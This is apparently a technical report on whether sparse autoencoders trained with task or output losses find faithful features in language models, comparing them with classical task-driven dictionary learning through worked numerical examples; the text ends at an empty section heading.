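# Do task-supervised sparse dictionaries find faithful features in language models?

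## Sparse dictionaries for language models, and what it means for a feature to be faithful

A sparse dictionary is a tool for interpreting the internal states of a neural network. It consists of a list of directions, usually far more than the internal state has dimensions, and a rule for writing each state as a sum of a few of them. In language models, researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one thing the model represents, such as the language of the text or the first letter of a word. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal states of a larger, already trained one.

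Most researchers train an SAE to reconstruct those internal states as accurately as possible. Some instead train it to keep the larger model's output unchanged, or add a loss for a particular labelled task, hoping to find directions more relevant to the model's behaviour. However, such a dictionary may give the right output while misrepresenting how the model produces it.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

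A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Each layer adds to the main list, or residual stream, and passes it on. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test subject, this list has 768 numbers.

Each number in a layer's activation is the output of a neuron. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one thing, which makes it hard to label the numbers individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

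The leading explanation is superposition. If a model represents each feature, meaning a property it has picked up from the text, as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron, it can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as some of the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks. One network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

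Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, which keeps interference low. High-dimensional spaces also help, because although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

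They also struggled to define a feature. They considered counting any function of the input, or only properties of the input that humans can understand, but tentatively preferred a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Nobody can check that definition by inspecting a real model. Many papers use *feature* and *latent* interchangeably, but it helps to separate them because the dispute is about whether latents are features. A feature is something the model itself represents or uses, and a latent is one coordinate of the code that an SAE produces.

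### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

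ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and the code gives the amount of each direction to add. If every latent could be active, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could trivially copy the activation, and the code would not help us understand it. Training therefore has to force most entries of the code to zero.

The older method adds a penalty on the total size of the code (the L1 norm), weighted by a constant $\lambda$:

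$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The other common method drops the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought it to language models. A TopK step in the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the squared error alone. The average number of active latents per token, known as L0, is then *k*, whereas with an L1 penalty one has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs better than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and that the gap widens with scale. Their largest dictionary, trained on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents, compared with up to 131,072 in Bricken and colleagues' work on a layer of 512 neurons.

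A case with three features and two dimensions is small enough to trace by hand. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates such a case with colours, and this example does the same. The dictionary directions are red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced round a circle. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with all biases zero, and its input is the activation (2, 0.3).

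The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2 for red, −0.74 for green and −1.26 for blue. The negative values are mostly interference, since a pure red activation of (2, 0) would give −1 for both green and blue. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the code (2, 0, 0) with one active latent. The decoder returns twice the red direction, (2, 0). This reconstruction is missing the 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09.

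With $\lambda = 0.1$, the L1 penalty adds 0.2, for a total loss of 0.29. A red value of 1.95 would be slightly less accurate but would lower the total loss to 0.2875, so training pushes the value below the correct value of 2. This is shrinkage, a known flaw of the L1 penalty. TopK with *k* = 1 gives the same code without this shrinkage.

The example also shows why sparsity matters. If red is active at 2 and green at 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), and this encoder scores red at 1.5, green at 0 and blue at −1.5. The code therefore omits green, even though green was active.

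Three other defects are common in trained dictionaries. Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents divide one general feature among them, as when an SAE has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a "starts with S" latent that did not activate on the word "short" because a latent for "short" carried the information instead. A dead latent is one that no longer activates on any input over a long stretch of data, which Gao and colleagues define as 10 million tokens.

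### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

We can't tell from a squared error of 0.09 whether the missing part mattered. To find out, researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model's weights stay frozen, so any change in the output comes from what the dictionary lost or distorted.

The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The cross-entropy increase is the loss with the reconstruction in place minus the loss without it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small on its test text, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability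 of about 1 in 23. One of the paper's ordinary SAEs, with about 69 active latents per token, raised the loss by 0.145, which lowers that probability to about 1 in 27.

Some papers instead report the share of the loss "recovered", compared with setting the activation to zero. This measure overstates the dictionary's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that dictionary inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

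Cross-entropy is also limited, because it depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next. Two models can assign that token the same probability but differ on all the others. KL divergence detects this difference because it measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another.

### What each training objective compares

The same insertion procedure can test a dictionary after training or provide its training signal. All three objectives below leave the language model frozen and constrain sparsity in some way.

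| Objective | What training compares | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction-only | The rebuilt activation at one layer | The original activation at that layer |
| End-to-end | The model's output with the dictionary inserted | The same model's output without it |
| Task-supervised | A prediction for a named task, made with the help of the dictionary | The correct label or result, as an addition to another loss |

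The right-hand column matters because end-to-end training uses the model's own output as its target, mistakes included, while a label comes from outside the model. When the model would have answered wrongly, a label loss rewards the dictionary for supporting an answer the model would not have given.

### Four claims under one word

Papers in this field call a dictionary "faithful" in at least four senses.

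A dictionary has representational fidelity if its reconstruction keeps what the original activation vector contained. It has behavioural faithfulness if the model makes the same predictions with the dictionary inserted. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses "faithfulness" only in the behavioural sense and makes no claim about what individual latents mean or cause.

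Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps leading to the output to stay the same. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares it to sorting a list, where many different algorithms produce the same result. Finally, functional relevance applies to one latent rather than a whole dictionary. A latent is functionally relevant if removing or altering it changes the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measures this by comparing the frozen model's output on the full reconstruction with its output on the reconstruction minus that latent. Using the original activation as the baseline would mix the latent's effect with the SAE's general reconstruction error.

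The colour example can show how these differ. Suppose the next layer takes the activation (2, 0.3) and computes two intermediate values, the first number unchanged and ten times the second, and the output is their sum. The original model then computes 2 and 3 and outputs 5. We can compare two dictionaries on this example. One is the SAE from before. The other is trained on the output alone, and its red latent has learned encoder weights (1, 10) instead of (1, 0).

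| | Activation | Intermediate values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 0.3) | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Reconstruction-trained dictionary | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Output-trained dictionary | (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 |

The reconstruction-trained dictionary has a tiny squared error but gets the output badly wrong. The output-trained one has a squared error of 9.09, a hundred times larger, but it reproduces the output exactly, here and for every other activation that leads to a positive output. It also needs only one latent, so neither the output loss nor the sparsity constraint penalizes it. But its steps are wrong, because the model got 3 of its 5 from the second number and the dictionary attributes all 5 to red. An ablation test would not reveal this error, because deleting the red latent drops the output from 5 to 0, which makes red look highly relevant.

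If the activation also contains a third number that no later layer uses, a latent that stores this number improves the reconstruction but has no functional relevance. A dictionary can therefore leave the number out and lose some representational fidelity without affecting any later step.

The four claims are not fully independent. If the reconstruction were exact, the later steps and the output would have to match those of the original model, because the rest of the model is frozen. They can differ because no sparse reconstruction of a real activation is exact.

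Braun and colleagues compared two dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the cross-entropy by almost the same amount, about 0.145. The one trained end-to-end used 27.5 active latents per token, against 69.4 for the one trained on reconstruction. But its reconstructions were on average only 0.31 times as long as the original vectors, against 0.92 for the other dictionary, and the activations in every later layer differed much more from the originals. The model can still work with the shortened vectors because it rescales the residual stream before using it. However, the shrinkage changes the balance between the stream and what later layers add to it, so the computation that follows is not quite the original one.

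He et al. found a milder gap in Qwen3-1.7B, a recent open model. Changing the number of active latents had only a limited effect on how much of the activations' variance their SAEs explained, but more active latents generally meant a smaller loss in the model's predictions, which anyone tuning a dictionary by explained variance alone would have missed.

Whether a latent counts as functionally relevant can also depend on how it is tested. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with known features and looked for latents whose directions matched them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 were silent in this way. One cause is an arrangement Elhage and colleagues had seen, in which two features point in opposite directions. If the matching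 score ignores the sign, a latent that represents one of them counts as a match for both. Bal could still steer the output by pushing the activation along the directions of some of these silent latents, so they had a causal effect when tested by addition but not by removal. Bal also checked a published GPT-2 small SAE and found 7 matches for 83 concepts. One of the 7 was silent, but the sample is too small to give a rate.

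Hoang and colleagues add that a latent's effect can vary with context. They removed individual latents in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found that few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction.

None of the four claims means that a latent is one of the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on synthetic data with known true features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

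### The trade in question

In this report, a downstream loss is any loss on the model's output or on a task. The question is whether adding such a loss makes latents more functionally relevant, and whether it does so by reducing representational fidelity, behavioural faithfulness or mechanistic faithfulness.

An end-to-end downstream loss directly optimises behavioural faithfulness, but it might make the dictionary less faithful to the activation and the intermediate steps. A downstream loss on labels might reduce behavioural faithfulness as well.

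Some losses of fidelity seem to matter little. Braun and colleagues looked at the direction along which GPT-2 small's activations vary most before layer 10. For tokens after the first, replacing the activation's component in that direction with a value taken from other text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 directions. A dictionary trained on the output and on later layers' activations mostly ignored the direction at those positions. The reconstruction-trained dictionary captured it faithfully, and had 593 latents in a cluster pointing partly away from it, compared with 2 in the other dictionary.

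Different intermediate steps are a more serious problem, at least if the purpose is to explain the model. Olah worries mainly about transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that read a layer's input and predict its output. Olah argues that an ordinary SAE only describes what an activation contains, and an awkward description won't mislead anyone about that, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation and can produce the same output through different steps. End-to-end SAEs seem to fall between the two. Like ordinary SAEs, they are applied at a single point in the model, but their training signal passes through all the computation that follows.

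The benefit of end-to-end training is also in doubt. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) shifted activations along the directions of various dictionaries and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The end-to-end directions had no stronger effect than those of ordinary SAEs. Directions from dictionaries with a lower L0 had more effect, so unless a comparison matches L0, an effect of sparsity could look like an effect of the training loss.

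Training a dictionary on the model's output also removes a way to test it. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that they could use a latent's downstream effects to check their dictionary because training had not used those effects. For a dictionary trained on the output, that check is no longer independent. Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They replied that we should want an explanation to account for more of the network's performance, so we may as well optimise for that. This is a fair reply if the aim is to explain performance. It is weaker if the aim is to learn how the model produces that performance, since the output-trained dictionary in the colour example would get a perfect score.

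## Task-driven dictionary learning before language models

Researchers were training sparse dictionaries for labelled tasks more than a decade before anyone applied an SAE to a language model. They worked mostly on images, learning dictionaries from small patches of photographs and using them to remove noise, and found that the sparse codes were also useful inputs for a classifier. Some then trained the dictionary and the classifier together. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, generalised this idea and gave an algorithm that could handle millions of examples.

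### A code without an encoder

In this literature, a dictionary is a matrix $D$ whose columns, the atoms, are the dictionary directions. There is no encoder. To get the code $\alpha^\star$ for a signal $x$, one solves an optimisation problem for that signal alone:

$$\alpha^\star(x, D) = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\alpha\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\alpha\|_2^2$$

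The first two terms balance squared error against the total size of the code, as the L1 loss of an SAE does. The third term makes the problem an elastic net, which guarantees a single solution and keeps that solution from changing abruptly when $x$ or $D$ changes slightly. Each atom can have a length of at most 1, because otherwise the atoms could grow while the code shrank, making the L1 penalty ineffective.

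Ordinary dictionary learning picks the $D$ that makes this minimum small on average over the data. One can then freeze $D$ and train a predictor $W$ on the codes. Mairal and colleagues instead choose the two jointly, so that the predictor does well on the target $y$:

$$\min_{D,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}_{y,x}\big[\ell_s\big(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D)\big)\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2$$

Here $\ell_s$ is a loss such as the squared or logistic loss, and the last term discourages large weights in $W$. Reconstruction error affects this objective only through $\alpha^\star$, the code that gives the best sparse reconstruction of $x$ with the dictionary. The task loss can therefore change a code only by changing the dictionary's atoms.

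### How to differentiate a solved code

Training $D$ by gradient descent requires the derivative of the code with respect to the atoms, which is awkward to compute when the code comes from a solver. The code also has kinks as a function of $D$, because a coefficient can shrink to exactly zero and then stay there. Bradley and Bagnell had avoided the kinks by smoothing the sparsity penalty, but a smoothed penalty makes coefficients small without making any of them exactly zero.

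Mairal and colleagues kept the true zeros. They proved that the kinks occur only where the set of active atoms changes, and that such signals are rare enough to drop out of an average over the data. Everywhere else, a small movement of the atoms leaves the active set $\Lambda$ as it was, and the active part of the code has an explicit formula:

$$\alpha^\star_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}(D_\Lambda^\top x - \lambda_1 s_\Lambda)$$

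$D_\Lambda$ contains only the active atoms, and $s_\Lambda$ holds the signs of their coefficients. Differentiating this formula and applying the chain rule gives the gradient for the dictionary, where $f$ is the expected task loss:

$$\nabla_D f = \mathbb{E}\big[-D\beta^\star\alpha^{\star\top} + (x - D\alpha^\star)\beta^{\star\top}\big]$$

$$\beta^\star_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\alpha_\Lambda}\ell_s, \qquad \beta^\star = 0 \text{ for inactive atoms}$$

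The auxiliary vector $\beta^\star$ is computed from the loss's gradient with respect to the code, which is how fast the loss rises as each active coefficient rises. Multiplying by the matrix inverse corrects for overlap between atoms. Suppose two active atoms of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, and the loss depends only on the first coefficient, with a gradient of (1, 0). With $\lambda_2 = 0$, $\beta^\star$ is (1.33, −0.67). The second atom is also updated, even though the predictor doesn't use its coefficient, because moving that atom would change the solver's value for the first coefficient.

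The same calculation shows that $\lambda_2$ limits the updates when two atoms are nearly identical. If their dot product is 0.99 and $\lambda_2 = 0$, $\beta^\star$ is about (50, −50), so the two atoms would receive very large, opposite updates. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, it is only (4.8, −4.3). The proof requires $\lambda_2$ to be positive, but Mairal and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments without trouble. In an experiment on compressed sensing, however, the algorithm did not converge until they made $\lambda_2$ positive.

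### One update by hand

The algorithm repeats a few steps, all of which appear in this example with two atoms. Let $D$ be the identity matrix, so the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and $\nu = 0$. The predictor is $w = (1, 1)$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w^\top\alpha)^2$.

1. Draw a labelled example. Here $x$ = (1.0, 0.1) and $y$ = 0.
2. Solve for the code. Because these atoms do not overlap, each coefficient can be found separately by soft-thresholding, an operation that *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) covers in detail: move each entry towards zero by $\lambda_1$, and stop at zero. The code is (0.8, 0).
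3. Record the active set, which is the first atom alone.
4. Compute $\beta^\star$. The prediction is 0.8 and the target is 0, so the loss is 0.32 and its gradient for the active coefficient is 0.8. The only active atom has length 1, so the inverse is 1 and $\beta^\star$ is (0.8, 0).
5. Choose the learning rate. Mairal and colleagues hold it constant for the first tenth of training and then let it fall in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* counts the iterations. Take 0.1 here.
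6. Move $w$ and $D$ against their gradients, and scale any atom longer than 1 back to length 1.

For the first atom, $-D\beta^\star\alpha^{\star\top}$ contributes (−0.64, 0). The signal minus its reconstruction is (0.2, 0.1), and multiplying this by 0.8 gives (0.16, 0.08). Adding the two contributions gives the gradient, (−0.48, 0.08). For the second atom, both contributions are zero because its coefficient and its entry in $\beta^\star$ are zero.

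The step takes the first atom to (1.048, −0.008), and the length limit brings it back to about (1.000, −0.0076), so the −0.48 has almost no effect. It arises because a longer atom could rebuild the same signal with a smaller coefficient, but the limit forbids longer atoms. The atom still tilts slightly away from $x$ and matches it less well, so its coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.7992 and the prediction moves towards 0. The squared reconstruction error rises from 0.0500 to 0.0516. The predictor also changes from (1, 1) to (0.936, 1), which accounts for most of the improvement in this example.

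This example left the inactive atom unchanged. An atom that no signal activates never changes, much like a dead latent in an SAE. *Supervised Deep Sparse Coding Networks* (2017) applies the same rule to stacks of dictionaries.

### Mixing the task with reconstruction

Labels are scarce and unlabelled images are plentiful, so Mairal and colleagues also proposed a semi-supervised version, which adds the ordinary reconstruction objective back in. With $\ell_u(x, D)$ standing for the minimum of the sparse coding problem, it reads:

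$$\min_{D,\,W}\; (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{y,x}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D))\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell_u(x, D)\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2$$

At $\mu = 1$ the dictionary learns from reconstruction alone, and at $\mu = 0$ from the task alone. The reconstruction term needs no labels, so it can use all the data.

We can add the reconstruction term to the hand-worked update. For the same signal, its gradient for the first atom is $-(x - D\alpha^\star)$ times the coefficient 0.8, or (−0.16, −0.08). This term tilts the atom towards the part of the signal that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, while the task term tilts it away by the same amount. At $\mu = 0.5$ the two tilts cancel. The combined gradient of (−0.32, 0) only lengthens the atom, and the length limit undoes that, so the dictionary does not change. The atom tilts in the task term's direction when $\mu$ is below 0.5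 and in the reconstruction term's direction when it is above.

The exact cancellation is specific to these numbers, and whether the two objectives conflict at all depends on the label. If the target had been 2, the prediction of 0.8 would have been too low, the task gradient would have been (0.72, −0.12), and both objectives would have tilted the atom towards the signal. A task loss doesn't have to work against reconstruction, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

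Mairal and colleagues tested the mixture on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with labels for only a few of them. They started at $\mu = 1$ and lowered it in steps of 0.1, training for 10,000 iterations at each value. Their best error rates were 5.81% with 300 labels, 3.55% with 1,000 and 1.81% with 5,000. An earlier neural network method had reached 7.18%, 3.21% and 1.52% on the same labelled sets, so the mixture did better only with 300 labels.

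They started from reconstruction in the fully supervised case too, because the joint problem has many poor local solutions and a bad starting point can lead to one of them. They first trained the dictionary $D$ without labels, then froze it and fitted $W$ to its codes, which is an easy convex problem. Finally, they trained $D$ and $W$ together. Researchers who fine-tune an SAE after training it on reconstruction follow the same order.

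### What supervision gained

The main test used all the labels in MNIST and in USPS, a smaller set of digits. Mairal and colleagues trained a separate dictionary and classifier for each of the ten digits, to distinguish it from the other nine. They enlarged the training set with copies of each image shifted by one pixel, and trained each dictionary for 40,000 iterations on batches of 200 images. The baseline kept the unsupervised dictionary and trained only the classifier, so the difference in performance between the two methods measures how much adjusting the atoms for the task helped.

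| Test error (%) by atoms per dictionary | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unsupervised dictionary | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| MNIST, supervised dictionary | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS, unsupervised dictionary | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS, supervised dictionary | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the supervised dictionaries with 50 atoms made 96 errors, while the unsupervised dictionaries with 300 atoms made 236. Each code had about 15 active atoms.

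An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even 300 atoms is far fewer than its number of dimensions. Mairal and colleagues remark that supervised dictionaries had not needed to be overcomplete, meaning larger than the signal's dimension. Overcomplete dictionaries reconstruct images better, but a classifier doesn't need perfect reconstruction if the code captures what separates the classes. An SAE for a language model is overcomplete because of superposition, so a small task-trained dictionary would leave out most of the model's features even if it classified perfectly.

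Supervision helped much less on other tasks. For telling small patches of authentic works by Pieter Bruegel the Elder from patches of imitations, the supervised dictionary classified 54.0% of patches correctly and the unsupervised one 51.9%, with a spread of about two points on each. For rebuilding 100-pixel patches from 20 random measurements, supervision lowered the mean squared error (multiplied by 100) from 35.4 to 34.5, a change about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The small gain is not surprising, since this task was itself a form of reconstruction.

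*Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2008) had already tested whether such gains on digits come from more informative atoms or only from a better match between dictionary and classifier. It used a similar mixed objective, though with the weight $\mu$ defined in the opposite direction, and cut the MNIST error from 4.33% to 1.05%. Mairal, Bach and colleagues then discarded the trained classifiers, computed new codes by plain reconstruction, and trained a new linear classifier on those codes. The dictionaries trained with the discriminative loss still gave much lower error than the one trained without it, so the supervision had changed the atoms in a way that a new classifier could use.

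Discriminative training does not always visibly change a dictionary's atoms. The 2008 paper also reports an experiment on telling two textures apart. With 30,000 training patches, the reconstructive version had an error rate of 18.99% and the discriminative version 14.26%, yet the two dictionaries looked much alike. The classifiers also differed, so the atoms may not account for the whole gap. Still, looking at the atoms would not have revealed a difference that mattered for the task.

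Bahrampour, Nasrabadi and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification*, review other ways to supervise the code. Some methods discourage classes from sharing atoms, while others pull together the codes of examples in the same class and push classes apart. Their own method learns one dictionary for each source of data, such as different camera views of a face, and encourages all the sources to use the same atoms. They too found that supervised dictionaries could classify better than reconstructive ones even when they were smaller.

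*Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) removes the need to derive the gradient by hand. It describes software that automatically differentiates through the solution of an optimisation problem, and demonstrates it on task-driven dictionary learning. The task was to predict cancer survival, scored by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression scored 72.4% on the raw data, but only 68.3% when applied after an unsupervised dictionary. The task-driven dictionary scored 73.2%, which only matches the raw data given margins of error of two to three points, but it used 100 times fewer variables.

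### From a solver to an encoder

An SAE replaces the solver with an encoder, which is a smaller change than it may seem. ISTA, a standard solver for sparse codes, starts with every coefficient at zero. It takes the part of the signal that the current code fails to reconstruct, computes its dot product with each atom, adds the results to the code, subtracts a threshold and, if codes must be non-negative, sets negative values to zero. Then it repeats. Liu, Chaman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction*, point out that the first pass, with a step size of 1, is the same as one layer of a neural network:

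$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x - \lambda)$$

This is an SAE encoder whose weights are the dictionary directions and whose biases are all $-\lambda$. An SAE stops after this one pass, although it can learn encoder weights that differ from its dictionary.

The colour example from the previous section shows what the later passes add. With red active at 2 and green at 1, the activation was (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder missed green. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first pass of ISTA also misses it, giving red 1.4, green 0 and blue 0. The second pass subtracts 1.4 times red from the activation, which leaves (0.1, 0.87). Green scores about 0.7 against this remainder and enters the code at 0.6. After enough passes, the code settles at red 1.8 and green 0.8, the true values less some shrinkage. The solver recovers green because it can subtract red's contribution before scoring green, whereas the encoder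 scores each direction against the whole activation, including the interference from red.

Learning better encoder weights cannot fully solve this. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that when two or more features can be active at once and a solver could recover them, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must get some codes wrong. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. On synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, full sparse coding produced codes that matched the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's did.

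Results on real activations are less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one with an ordinary SAE encoder, one with a deeper encoder and one with an iterative solver. A language model then described 500 latents from each, and they scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents would activate. The median score was around 0.6 for both the SAE and the solver, and 0.83 for the deeper encoder. The solver reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than the SAE, though with fewer active latents, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for that scale.

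The dictionary may be a bigger problem than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a solver. On synthetic data with new combinations of features, this did not close the gap. The solver recovered the features almost perfectly when they gave it the true dictionary, so the errors came mostly from the directions the SAE had learned. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a solver with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight concept-detection datasets they used from SAEBench, a 2025 suite of SAE tests.

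Researchers usually accept an encoder because it takes less computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that conventional methods run an algorithm to find the code for every activation, which does not scale to modern language models. Each digit dictionary above used about 8 million training images, counting repeats, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a model with only one layer.

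Bricken and colleagues also had a second reason for using a simple encoder. They tried several classical methods and worried that these might be "too strong", meaning that a solver could recover features from an activation that the model itself cannot read. An encoder with one linear map and a ReLU resembles a layer of the model, so it can extract roughly what the model could. O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because several layers of computation produce an activation and a simple encoder may be unable to untangle the result. But Bricken and colleagues were concerned with what later layers can read, and those layers may not be able to recover every feature that went into an activation.

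### What carries over to language models

Several parts of the classical method carry over almost unchanged. Training a task-supervised SAE involves the same choice of the weight $\mu$, and starting from a reconstruction-trained dictionary is as sensible as it was in 2010. Transcoders also have a precedent, since Mairal and colleagues trained dictionaries for regression, where $y$ is a vector and the prediction is $W\alpha^\star(x, D)$. They used this to turn black-and-white dot patterns back into greyscale images. If $x$ were a layer's input and $y$ that layer's output, this would be close to a transcoder with a solver in place of its encoder.

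A learned encoder does remove one restriction, however. The solver chooses every code to reconstruct $x$, whatever the task. In the previous section's example, the output-trained dictionary gave the activation (2, 0.3) a red value of 5, with the red direction still at (1, 0). A solver would return a red value of at most 2, because 5 times the red direction is (5, 0), which is far from (2, 0.3). The output-trained dictionary could give a value of 5 because its encoder had separate weights, which training could change without changing the dictionary direction. In an SAE, a task loss can change both the encoder weights and the dictionary directions.

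The purpose is also different. Olshausen and Field introduced learned dictionaries in the 1990s to model cells in the visual cortex, so the unsupervised work began with a question about an existing mechanism. The supervised work started from pixels and labels supplied by people, and trained a new predictor $W$ that could use the code in any way that lowered the error. There was no earlier computation from $x$ to $y$ for the atoms to misdescribe, so Mairal and colleagues were right to judge their dictionaries by error on new images. In a language model, the layers after the dictionary already compute something from the activation. A dictionary can predict $y$ very well from directions that those layers never use, and test error would not reveal this.

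## Training on reconstruction alone, and what squared error leaves undecided

No sparse code reconstructs a real activation exactly, so a dictionary trained on reconstruction alone has to leave something out. Under squared error, what it leaves out depends on how much activations vary along each direction, not on whether the model uses that direction.

### Variance against use

Suppose an activation varies independently along two perpendicular directions, each with a mean of zero. One, the nuisance direction, has variance 9, and no later layer uses it. The other, the driver direction, has variance 1, and the model's output depends only on it. The dictionary can represent only one of the two directions.

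Omitting a direction increases the average squared error by the variance along that direction. We now add an output loss with weight $\beta$ and define the sensitivity $c$ as how much the output loss rises per unit of squared error along the driver.

| Direction kept | Squared error | Weighted output loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 1 | $\beta c$ | $1 + \beta c$ |
| Driver | 9 | 0 | 9 |

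With $\beta = 0$, training keeps the nuisance direction. The dictionary then explains 90% of the variance, but the model's output no longer responds to its input. The output loss changes which direction the dictionary keeps only if $\beta c$ exceeds 8, in which case the dictionary keeps the driver. If the output is four times the driver's value and the output loss is also a squared error, then $c$ is 16 and $\beta$ only needs to exceed 0.5.

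*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies this weighting at the last step of a model, where a matrix turns the final activation into logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities. If the matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error along the second. Xiao and Wilson trained some SAEs on the logits and others on the same information with these multipliers removed. They tested all 18 combinations of three small language models, three text datasets and two sparsity levels. The SAEs trained without the multipliers reconstructed the unscaled activation better in all 18, and those trained on the logits reconstructed the logits better in 17.

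In Xiao and Wilson's synthetic data, which of these weightings finds features better depends on whether the features are sparse before or after the scaling. They generated activations from 16 known directions, two active at a time, and measured the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones. Training without the multipliers scored 0.84 when the features were sparse before the scaling and 0.48 when they were sparse after it. Training with the multipliers scored 0.50 and 0.84, respectively. So squared error on the activation works best if the model's features are sparse in the activation's own units, but nobody knows a real model's true features well enough to check whether they are.

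### The same error from different dictionaries

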